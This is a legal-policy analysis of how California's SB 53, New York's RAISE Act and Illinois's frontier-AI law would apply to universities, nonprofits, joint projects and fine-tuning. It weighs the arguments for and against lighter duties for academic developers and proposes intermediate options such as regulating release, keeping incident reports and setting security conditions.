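SB 53 does not define "person", and the code around it does not seem to either. The code's general provisions define "county", "city" and "State" but not "person", at least in the 2005 edition reproduced in Justia's *2005 California Business and Professions Code Sections 1-35 General Provisions* (2005).

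California courts start by presuming that general words in a statute do not cover government agencies. According to Corrigan, this presumption excludes an agency only if covering it would infringe the government's sovereign powers. Otherwise, a court may conclude that the legislature meant the general words to include public bodies.

The University of California lost a similar argument in a 1976 case, when it claimed that limits on usury, the charging of unlawfully high interest, did not apply to it. The state constitution gives the university's governing corporation, the Regents, broad powers to run it without interference from the legislature. When the California Supreme Court later summarized its decision in *San Francisco Labor Council v. Regents* (1980), it said the university was so autonomous that, unlike other state agencies, it was subject to the same usury laws as private universities.

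The 1980 opinion also confirmed that general laws protecting public health, safety and welfare may apply to the university. SB 53 fits that description well. The university could argue that having to write a framework for a research model intrudes on its academic affairs, but the law does not dictate what professors study or forbid them to publish it. Writing down how it manages a catastrophic risk would hardly stop the university from teaching or doing research. The University of California would therefore probably owe SB 53's main duties.

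SB 53's whistleblower rules are different because they are in the Labor Code. Corrigan cites several decisions holding that Labor Code provisions generally do not cover public employers unless they say so. Another section of the code expressly extends California's general whistleblower law to University of California employees, but SB 53's chapter has no similar extension. A safety researcher at Berkeley could probably rely on the general law but not on SB 53's additional protections.

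The University of California would thus have duties in California but probably not in New York or Illinois, while Columbia would have none in New York, its home state.

#### SUNY and its research foundation

SUNY would have no duties under New York's law on either reading of "person", because its campuses are accredited universities in the state and the hypothetical project is research on AI models. The definition would matter if the universities later used their models commercially. Columbia would lose its exemption and be subject to all the duties, but SUNY could still argue that it was not a "person".

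California would have practical difficulty enforcing its law against SUNY. In *Franchise Tax Board v. Hyatt* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that a private person cannot sue a state in another state's courts without the first state's consent. A suit by California's attorney general would raise a different question, but SUNY would surely claim immunity as part of New York's government.

The Research Foundation for SUNY, a private nonprofit corporation, administers most of the university's outside research funding, roughly $1 billion a year. If the foundation signed the computing contract and employed the staff who trained the model, it could itself be the frontier developer. Because it is a nongovernmental corporation and not an accredited college, on a strict reading it would owe all the duties under New York's law for work that would have been exempt if SUNY had employed the staff directly.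 The foundation could reply that it was only acting for SUNY, and a court might well accept that. The university could avoid the dispute by making the campus responsible for the training run.

#### Small institutes controlled by public universities

The definition of "person" also affects the revenue test. An "affiliate" is a person that controls a developer, is under its control or shares a controlling owner with it. If a state university is not a person, it cannot be an affiliate, and its revenue does not count toward the test.

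Suppose two nonprofit institutes in Illinois, each with $40 million in revenue, train the same model. Northwestern controls one and the University of Illinois controls the other. Northwestern's institute would be a large frontier developer and need an annual audit. The other institute would have only the basic duties, although the university that controls it is equally large. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this difference, and it could fix it by adding public universities to the definition of an affiliate.

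### A university and a company training together

In California, each partner's status depends on how much computing it "has used, or intends to use". If the company used 1.5 × 10^26 operations and Columbia used the other 0.5 × 10^26, only the company would be a frontier developer. If they split the run equally, each would have used exactly 10^26 operations. On a literal count, the law would then cover neither, as with the three universities in the earlier example.

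California's attorney general could reasonably respond that a training run produces one model, so each partner uses all the computing that goes into it, regardless of who pays for which chips. Columbia's researchers would be using the company's chips whenever their code ran on them. If a court agreed, both partners would be frontier developers, and Columbia's revenue would put it in the stricter tier.

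New York and Illinois reduce this problem by treating a "group of persons acting in concert" as a person, so the partnership can be the developer whatever each partner's share. In New York, Columbia would keep its own exemption for the research, but the company and the partnership could not use it. In practice, the company would have to publish the documents and report incidents, so its contract with Columbia should give it the information it needs.

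The partnership's tier is harder to determine. A new partnership may have no revenue of its own, so its tier would depend on its affiliates' revenue. If Columbia and a company with $50 billion in revenue had equal votes, each might deny that it controlled the project. If both denials were accepted, the partnership could have only the basic duties. A court would probably find that they controlled it jointly, since the definition of an affiliate covers direct and indirect control. The company could also be a large frontier developer itself if it had used enough computing.

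The result would change if the company gave Columbia the computing power and took no part in the work. Columbia alone would then have trained the model, and its exemption would apply in New York. Whether anyone had duties in New York would therefore depend on the contract, even though the same people might do much the same research under either arrangement. A "gift" would look more like a joint project if the company's engineers ran the training or the company received exclusive rights to the model.

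If a public university such as the University of Illinois is not a "person" under the law, it and a company running a joint project might not form a "group of persons." The attorney general would then have to show that the company itself had used more than 10^26 operations.

### The professors' start-up

The start-up in the table has no duties because, like a start-up that buys a model outright, it has not trained anything. Selling access to thousands of businesses would not change this, since revenue determines only which tier a frontier developer falls into.

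New York's exemption probably would not cover Columbia's licensing of the model, but Columbia still might not have to publish a transparency report. A developer must publish one when it deploys a "new" frontier model or a substantially modified version. If Columbia had posted the weights as exempt research in 2028 and licensed the same model to the start-up in 2030, it could argue that the model was no longer new. It would still need a framework covering the commercial work, because that duty does not depend on a new release.

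If the professors' company trained the model itself and had less than $500 million in revenue, it would have the basic duties in all three states, even if every employee was also a Columbia professor. Columbia's revenue would count only if Columbia controlled the company, and a university with a small stake in a start-up usually does not control it.

### Fine-tuning an open-weight frontier model

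A university laboratory is more likely to fine-tune an existing model. Suppose a company releases the 2 × 10^26 model and a Stanford laboratory fine-tunes it for a month on four A100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, the laboratory would use about 1.3 × 10^21 operations, or 1/77,000 of the threshold. Whether this fine-tuning makes Stanford a frontier developer depends on how two definitions interact.

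The definition of a frontier model counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The laboratory's version took slightly more than 2 × 10^26 operations in total, so it is a frontier model. A state could argue that fine-tuning is a form of training, so Stanford trained the model and is a frontier developer.

This argument is weak in California and New York because of how they define a frontier developer. The person must train a frontier model and must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing to pass the threshold. If the company's computing counted toward Stanford's total, the second requirement would add nothing, because everyone who trained a frontier model would meet it. Under the stronger reading, only Stanford's own computing counts, so Stanford is not a frontier developer.

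Davis Polk correctly notes that the threshold in both states includes later fine-tuning of a preceding model. That rule classifies the model but doesn't determine who becomes responsible for it. On the stronger reading, the rule still stops a company from training a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, adding another 2 × 10^25 of its own later, and claiming that neither stage passed the threshold.

California's legislative findings also suggest that SB 53 does not cover people merely for adapting a downloaded model on a few chips. The Legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and that models from such companies might need additional legislation in future. The attorney general could cite SB 53's instruction to interpret the law liberally, but a court should not use that instruction to remove a condition from a definition.

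The Illinois law is most naturally read the same way, since the words "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" would otherwise be unnecessary. But Stanford would have more reason for concern there because of the looser wording described earlier.

The stronger reading does leave a gap. Suppose a company trains and releases a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, and Stanford trains it further with 2 × 10^24, which would cost about $2.8 million on H100 chips at $2 an hour. The result is a frontier model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations, but nobody would have to publish a transparency report for it, because the company stayed below the threshold and Stanford used only a fiftieth of the threshold. This is the best argument for adding the two developers' computing together, but doing so would cover every laboratory that fine-tuned a frontier model,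 which is too broad a rule for such a small gap.

If a court accepted that argument, a professor's small experiment could require Stanford to write a framework for the entire model, hire an auditor in Illinois and register in two states. New York's exemption would also become useful to ordinary laboratories as soon as they began fine-tuning models above the threshold. A New York University group studying how fine-tuning changes a model's behavior would be exempt, but chemists at the same university who fine-tuned the same model to find catalysts might not be.

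Distillation is legally safer for a laboratory under either reading. A small model trained on a frontier model's answers is a new model, not a modified copy, so only the computing used to train the small model should count. MultiState notes that New York's final law drops the 2025 bill's rule on distilled models.

California's yearly review of its definitions may be the earliest opportunity to clarify how fine-tuning is counted. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments until June 2026. The department could propose a sentence saying that a person who modifies another developer's model counts only their own computing. Even if California's legislature enacted it, the change would not bind Illinois, where the wording is most in need of clarification.

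## Arguments for and against lighter duties for academic and nonprofit developers

Legislators in New York and California have said little about why they did or did not exempt universities, so the arguments come mostly from writing on other subjects, such as compliance costs, free speech or laboratory safety. Several of these arguments support lighter duties for some non-commercial developers, but few support New York's rule, which fully exempts accredited colleges but gives independent nonprofits no exemption.

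### Compliance costs

In UC Law San Francisco's *Unpacking California's AI Safety Legislation* (2024), visiting law professor Zac Henderson praised SB 1047's focus on a narrow class of critical harms, but he thought its paperwork would burden small companies most, while the largest would absorb it easily. He was writing about companies, but a research institute with no legal department is in much the same position as a small one.

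There appears to be no official estimate of what any of the three enacted laws would cost a university. The nearest figure is in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), which prompted several language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate the hours a frontier company would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $150 an hour for staff time, the first year would cost about $160,000 to $420,000.

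These numbers are uncertain. Rinehart's description matches the stricter March 2025 text, not New York's lighter final law. The method is also doubtful, because nobody had yet complied with such a law. In a similar exercise, AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, two language models estimated that complying with a California risk assessment rule would take 400 to 580 hours in the first year, while the official estimate was 120. European figures are no better as a guide, because the EU's AI Act imposes different duties. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for making some systems comply with that act.

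Even the high estimate of $420,000 is only about a third of 1 percent of the cost of a $123 million training run, so an institute that can pay for the run can also afford the paperwork. This comparison is less useful when the computing is donated, since the institute may have little cash of its own. But an independent institute with $40 million in revenue would have only the basic duties, which should take far fewer hours.

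Large universities would have the full duties, and they already spend heavily on compliance. Bacon's *How the Feds Run Virginia's Colleges and Universities Now* reports a study of 13 institutions by Vanderbilt University and the Boston Consulting Group. Federal regulation cost them between 3 and 11 percent, with a median of 6.4, and research grants and contracts accounted for the largest costs. A university could cite these figures as evidence that it can't take on more compliance work, while a state could cite them as evidence that the university already has the staff to do it.

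The smallest organizations may not bear the heaviest burden. The economists Trebbi and Zhang found that the share of spending that goes to regulatory compliance peaks at workplaces with around 500 employees. But their study covers business regulation in general, and a fixed fee for a yearly audit could still take a larger share of a small institute's budget.

The cost argument therefore supports a revenue threshold more than an academic exemption. The argument is strongest for fine-tuning. If a court read Illinois's loose wording to cover the Northwestern laboratory that spent $5,600 adapting a downloaded model, the lowest compliance estimate would be nearly 30 times the cost of the experiment. Adding a sentence to the law to exclude people who only fine-tune would solve this problem for companies and hobbyists as well as academics.

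### Commercial pressure to release early

In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Assemblymember Alex Bores, the act's sponsor, uses an example to explain the case for regulating companies. One company tests a model for six months and a rival tests for three. The rival launches first and takes customers, so the first company cuts its own testing next time. A law that binds both companies removes the advantage of shorter testing.

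If companies cut corners mainly because of competition, the case for regulating universities is weaker, because a university that sells no models has no customers to lose. Bores does not make this argument in the article, but it is consistent with the exemption in his bill.

Universities don't face commercial pressure, so it is fair to expect somewhat more patience from them before they release a model. They have other reasons to hurry, though, because professors compete to publish first and doctoral students may need to finish before their funding ends. Inexperience can also cause accidents without any competition, and a laboratory that posts its model's weights too soon can't take them back. The absence of commercial pressure is weak evidence of how well a university would protect or test a model.

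### OpenAI's change of form

OpenAI's history is a partial test of whether a developer's legal form predicts its conduct. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders said that not needing to earn a financial return would let them focus on benefiting humanity, and they promised to encourage their researchers to publish.

In February 2019, while still wholly a nonprofit, OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse. The next month it set up a for-profit subsidiary, saying it needed far more money for computing than donations could supply. Early investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit's board kept control. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November.

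OpenAI became more secretive as it became more commercial. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and the computing power used to train it, citing both competition and safety. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days, after employees threatened to leave. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of the company and kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

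This history partly supports the view that commercial interests change how a developer behaves. It gives less support to basing lighter duties on legal form, because a nonprofit was formally in charge throughout, including while OpenAI competed hardest for customers. OpenAI also published more about catastrophic risk after 2019 than before, including its first framework on the subject in December 2023. It changed its form because of the price of computing, and any nonprofit that tried to keep up with the largest companies would face the same problem.

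It is only one case, and Ai2 has stayed a nonprofit and still publishes its data and code, although it trains much smaller models. A university also can't easily become a company, but it can license its model to one, and the New York texts handle such licensing badly.

An exemption based solely on nonprofit status would have covered OpenAI in early 2019. After that, its lawyers could have argued that the exemption still applied because a nonprofit controlled the business. The enacted laws avoid this problem for nonprofits by counting affiliates' revenue, so having a foundation above it does not lighten OpenAI's duties.

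### Whether universities already review the work

Supporters of academic research often point out that it is public and that other people check it. When the research is in fact public, that openness is a good argument for lighter duties. For example, anyone can inspect the data and code behind Ai2's models, so a transparency report listing their languages and intended uses would add almost nothing.

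The second half of the argument is weaker. Peer reviewers judge whether a paper's findings are sound, usually after the model has been built and sometimes after it is online. They don't inspect the security of the machines that hold the model's weights.

Federal rules give university ethics boards, known as institutional review boards, authority only over research on human subjects, meaning living people whom researchers study directly or through identifiable private information. Training a model on public text often falls outside that definition. Under the same rules, boards are not supposed to weigh the possible long-range effects of applying what the research discovers. A board following these rules could approve a study in which volunteers chat with a new model, and never consider whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

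University review boards have missed risky computing research before. In a project that became notorious in 2021, University of Minnesota researchers sent deliberately flawed code to the volunteers who maintain the Linux operating system to see whether they would notice. The university's board had decided the project was not human research. The volunteers disagreed and temporarily banned the university from contributing.

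Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has tried a broader approach. Since 2020, it has required researchers seeking certain grants to describe the risks their project poses to society, and how they will address them, before they receive the money. In the first year, a panel reviewed 41 proposals, and 58 percent of the researchers surveyed said the process had influenced their project's design. This is encouraging, but the panel reviews proposals and does not test finished models, and projects with other funding do not have to undergo review.

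### Academic freedom and the First Amendment

US courts give academic speech strong protection. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect that protection to cover AI research at universities and, to a somewhat lesser extent, commercial research. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, which began when Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program and the government told him he needed an export license. A federal district court held in 1996 that his source code was speech, but the litigation never produced a binding precedent.

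Mark and Scher doubt that the same protection extends to a model's weights, because engineers read and discuss training code but nobody uses billions of numerical parameters to express an idea to another person. One contributor to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, disagrees, arguing that language models are pure speech and that courts should apply the strictest review to rules on them. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that a model's answers deserve weaker protection because they communicate neither the user's thoughts nor the developer's.

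Much of this debate concerns stricter rules than the states have. Mark and Scher examined government approval of releases and official secrecy for research. SB 53, SB 315 and the rewritten RAISE Act let a university train and publish what it likes, but they compel it to make statements, which raises a different First Amendment question.

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that how strictly a court reviews a transparency law can depend on whether the statements it requires are commercial. Courts have usually been lenient about factual disclosures connected with a sale. For other required statements, the default is strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive this test.

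Elon Musk's company xAI is testing this doctrine against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He reasoned that the summaries probably count as commercial speech because they help people compare models, but he warned that xAI might still win. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). A broad ruling for xAI could also endanger all three frontier laws (Transformer, *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*).

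Judge Bernal's reasoning would be hard to apply to a university that gives its model away. If Stanford posted weights for free and sold nothing, it could argue that strict scrutiny applied because there was no transaction for the disclosures to inform. A state would then have the most difficulty defending its law against the developers that New York exempts. This seems a better constitutional argument for an exemption than a general appeal to academic freedom, since it would apply even to duties that don't interfere with research.

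The state would still have a decent case. Preventing mass deaths is about as compelling an interest as a government can have, and a release date and contact details are plain facts. The framework is also the developer's own policy, and the Ninth Circuit has suggested that a state may require companies to disclose policies they already have. Summaries of risk assessments are easier to challenge because they require judgments about a disputed danger.

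### Expertise outside the companies

If only companies train frontier models, only their employees will know in detail how training makes a model dangerous. That matters because the companies' own safety checks are uneven. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale harm.

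*AI research and investment face regulatory headwinds if RAISE Act becomes law*, an opinion article in amNewYork, applied a version of this argument to the RAISE Act. It argued that the academic exemption was too vague to protect partnerships between universities and companies, and so threatened Empire AI. The complaint about vagueness was fair, but the threat to Empire AI was not very plausible because its machines would need years to train one frontier model.

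An exemption also does little to create independent experts. Most such experts study models that others trained, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that organizations that only use, host or build on another developer's model are not frontier developers. Academics lack computing power and access to companies' model weights, a shortage that worried Fei-Fei Li in 2024. California's proposed public computing cluster is meant to address part of that shortage. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the cluster as a sign that the state wants high-end computing to spread beyond the largest firms. An exemption would matter for the rarer project that must observe a large training run from the inside, for example to learn when a dangerous ability first appears.

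### The danger of the model itself

The main argument against lighter duties is that a model's abilities don't depend on its developer's motives. Mark and Scher conclude that a system for screening powerful models must cover universities as well as industry. Bores describes how MIT students without scientific training used chatbots to identify, in under an hour, viruses that could cause a pandemic and ways to obtain them. A chatbot that a university trained for linguistics research could have been just as useful to them.

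Universities are unlikely to train such models today, and one reply is that laws should consider how likely a harm is. This is a poor defense of an exemption, because universities don't need one while they stay below 10^26 operations, and a university that crosses that threshold can no longer be assumed to stay below it.

A better argument for lighter duties is that the first university frontier model will probably arrive years after companies have released stronger ones, so it may add little danger. That could well be right, but it would be equally true of a start-up's model with the same abilities, so it supports raising the threshold for all developers.

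### Stolen weights and university networks

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the same model whether the owner is a company or a university. Universities may be easier to steal from because they admit thousands of new users every year, host visitors from other institutions and let laboratories run their own computers.

There is some evidence of weak security, though none of it concerns frontier models:

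- In May 2020, intruders with stolen login details broke into academic supercomputers in several European countries. The operators of ARCHER, Britain's national research machine in Edinburgh, had to take it offline.
- In Britain's 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey, 91 percent of higher education institutions had identified a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 43 percent of businesses. The university sample was small, and many of the attacks were only fraudulent emails.
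- In June 2025 a hacker stole personal data on almost 870,000 people from Columbia.
- Pennsylvania State University agreed in 2024 to pay $1.25 million over claims that it had not met the security terms of defense and space contracts. Georgia Tech's research corporation agreed to pay $875,000 over similar claims in 2025. In that case, federal lawyers alleged that a laboratory which itself studied cybersecurity had gone without antivirus software.

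The European case is the most relevant because a university would probably train a frontier model on a shared research computer. The Columbia theft involved administrative records, which are kept on different systems. The two American settlements resolved allegations without a finding of liability.

Companies can be breached too, and a leading company's weights are a more tempting target than a university's. But the largest developers can afford dedicated security teams, and they must describe in a framework how they secure their unreleased weights. New York's exemption removes that duty for universities and does not replace it.

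### Whether the duties ask much of academics

A law that mostly requires publication should suit academics, who already publish as part of their jobs. The documents also need not commit a developer to much. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that nothing in SB 53 stops a company from announcing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk, so a university such as Stanford could comply with a short, honest document.

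Some of the duties are less familiar to professors. A large university would have to report incidents within days, send the state regular summaries of internal risks and, in Illinois, be audited every year. Researchers also choose what to publish and when, but a framework would commit the whole university to a policy, with penalties for breaking it.

But if the duties are so light, exempting a university from them can't do much damage either. Since the 2026 rewrite, New York mainly gives up information through its exemption.

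### The precedent of dangerous pathogens

Biologists have worked for decades under rules that make no exception for academic research. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, including anthrax and ricin, must register with the Federal Select Agent Program. At the end of 2024, the program counted 230 registered organizations, of which 36 percent were academic and 17 percent commercial. Many of the rest were government laboratories.

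The controls are much stricter than anything in the frontier AI laws. The FBI checks everyone who applies for access, and 8,902 people had approval at the end of 2024. Inspectors made 196 visits that year. Laboratories need permission to transfer an agent and must report any theft, loss or release immediately, even if nobody is hurt.

The program reports no deaths among laboratory workers since 2003, and no known illnesses among the public, from work in the laboratories it regulates. This good record shows that universities can do useful research under the same rules as companies, but it doesn't measure how many scientists gave up a project to avoid the paperwork.

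A newer policy treats the two sectors in the opposite way from New York. The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous and requires independent review of experiments that might do so. The administration released it on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). A university that receives federal money for life sciences must screen all such research on its premises, including work that private donors pay for, while a company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same.

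Restrictions on pathogen research differ between federally and privately funded work because of the government's legal authority, not the risk involved. The government can attach conditions to its grants, but it says it needs new legislation to stop privately funded work. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that earlier policies had the same gap. Some infectious disease experts object that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). Computer scientists could make the same complaint about a frontier AI law that went beyond disclosure.

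The 2026 policy also does not prohibit purely computational work, even when researchers use software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country or body of concern takes part. A university could therefore train an AI model that designs viruses without violating the policy.

### The precedent of export controls

Export law does exempt academic research if it can be freely published. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign student can count as an export, even inside the United States. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) therefore generally exempts information from "fundamental research", as described earlier.

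A university can lose this protection if it signs a single contract that lets a sponsor veto publication or exclude foreigners, or if a professor signs a private confidentiality agreement, according to the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions*. *Export Exclusions* also notes that the exclusion covers information, not physical goods. The trouble usually starts with company money, because firms pay for research they hope to turn into products, according to Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research* (2018).

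A test of openness would be a perverse rule for releasing frontier models, because a laboratory that published its weights would pass, while one that withheld them because they seemed dangerous might fail.

Exempting published work makes sense in export law because the aim is to keep technology from foreign rivals, and nobody can keep a published result secret. A January 2025 federal rule applied the same logic to AI. It controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The rule did not cover published weights. It also did not cover any model trained with less computing than the most advanced published one, as the National Law Review explained, so the threshold would have risen as developers released stronger open models. The Commerce Department announced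 in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

The rising threshold is worth copying. It would exempt a university whose model was much less capable than those anyone could already download, without requiring a judge to define academic research.

The pathogen rules are the better guide for regulating the training of a frontier model and the storage of its weights. They impose duties on anyone who holds a dangerous pathogen, including anyone who later acquires it. A state law written the same way would also cover the start-up that licenses a model from Columbia. The export exclusion is a better guide for papers, lectures and training methods, which none of the three states regulates.

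The pathogen comparison has limits. Scientists know that anthrax is deadly before they order it, but a developer can't know what a model will be able to do until the model is at least partly trained, and 10^26 operations is only a rough sign of danger. A thief can copy weights without removing the original, so an inventory check won't reveal the theft. Once a model is public, registering everyone who has a copy is practically impossible.

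### Options between full duties and none

A legislature could impose lighter duties on universities than on companies without exempting universities entirely. The table compares how New York's exemption and three narrower ones would apply to a university whose research model is above the threshold.

| Rule | The model stays on the university's machines | A thief copies the weights | The university posts the weights |
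|---|---|---|---|
| New York's exemption | No duties | No report | No duties, if the release counts as research |
| Exempt training, regulate release | No duties | No report | Same duties as a company |
| Keep only incident reports | No regular paperwork | Report, if the law counts theft without injury | Reports of later incidents, but no assessment beforehand |
| Exempt only secure laboratories | No duties while security meets the standard | Theft less likely; exemption may end | Little effect |

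#### Exempting training but not release

This option applies the duties at public release, when a mistake becomes permanent. It would have imposed no duties on the university chemists in the earlier examples while they used a model to look for catalysts, but it would have required their university to assess the model before releasing it publicly. Small nonprofits in all three states already have a similar arrangement, because they owe a transparency report only when they deploy a model.

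It is hard to define what counts as release. Sharing weights with a few named researchers is ordinary science and should stay easy, but the weights can leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone posted them publicly. A sensible rule would let a university share weights with laboratories that agree in writing to protect them, and would treat any wider sharing as a release.

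#### Keeping incident reports

Incident reporting takes little work, since a university with no incidents has nothing to report. The reports also give the state information that published papers would not provide in time.

However, keeping the present duty would achieve little, because theft of the weights counts only if someone is hurt. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered theft, unauthorized access and accidental release whenever they gave clear evidence of increased risk, as the National Law Review explained at the time.

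OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, under the EU's AI Act. Uncertainty about what the Act covers may be part of the reason, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. If companies with large legal departments can be unsure what they must report, a physics laboratory will be too. The states should therefore list reportable events plainly, and restore theft to the list for companies as well.

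#### Conditions on security

A state could exempt a university only while it protects its model weights to a set standard. The federal pathogen policy similarly requires researchers who want funding for experiments that might prove dangerous to submit a plan with safeguards such as strict cybersecurity and limits on who can enter the laboratory. If they fail to recognize and report dangerous work, they can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

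This option addresses the clearest weakness in the universities' case, but it is the most expensive of the three. Securing a cluster that hundreds of projects share would cost more than writing a framework. The option would also require an inspector, because the Pennsylvania and Georgia cases arose from universities' alleged failure to do what their contracts required. Neither the expense nor the inspection seems unreasonable for a model that cost $100 million to train. But the security requirement is pointless if the university plans to post the model's weights soon.

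The three options work best together. A university or independent nonprofit could skip the framework, the regular risk summaries and the audit while its model stayed on secure machines. It would still have to tell the state that the model existed and report any theft, and it would take on the same duties as a company before releasing the model publicly. New York's legislature would have to rewrite the exemption, since the oversight office's rules can't apply to exempt research.
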